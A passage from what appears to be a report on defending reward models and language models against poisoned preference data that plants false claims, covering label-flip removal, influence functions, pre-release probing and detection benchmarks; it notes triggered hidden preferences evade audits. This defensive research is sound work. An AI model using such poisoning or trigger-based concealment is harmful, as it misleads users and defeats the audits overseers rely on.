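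Removal helped most when the attacker had reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest effect, but it also removes correctly labeled pairs. If a developer assumes that 10% of labels are false and none are, training loses the 10% of good pairs whose two answers differ most. The tests covered reversed labels, not ratings of answers that an attacker had prompted, so the method might miss poisoned pairs whose two answers are similar.

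Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) used them to detect common biases among people who label preference data. A developer could use the same method to find a group of ratings that all push a reward model towards one claim, though the paper did not test it on this attack.

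### Testing for planted claims before release

Because general tests may miss a planted claim, a developer has to look for it directly. The developer can find candidates in the feedback log, such as unusual statements that received many upvotes, then ask the old and new models about each one and investigate any large change in their answers.

Two-option questions detect shifts that rarely appear in ordinary answers. A rise from 5% to 51% would be obvious after a few dozen questions. The developer also has to sample open-ended answers to estimate how often users would see the claim. If a model repeats the claim in 5% of them, sampling 59 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

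Such a test should use a model trained on the full mixture of data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a developer who trained a trial model on only the poisoned lists would have found nothing wrong.

Researchers have measured how well some tests detect poisoning in finished models, but not for this attack. Draganov and colleagues found that audits after training sometimes revealed the hidden preference, but worked less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting poisoned models. It covers four kinds of attack, which affect refusals, opinions, attitudes to a named person and the classification of harmful prompts, but it does not cover planted false facts.
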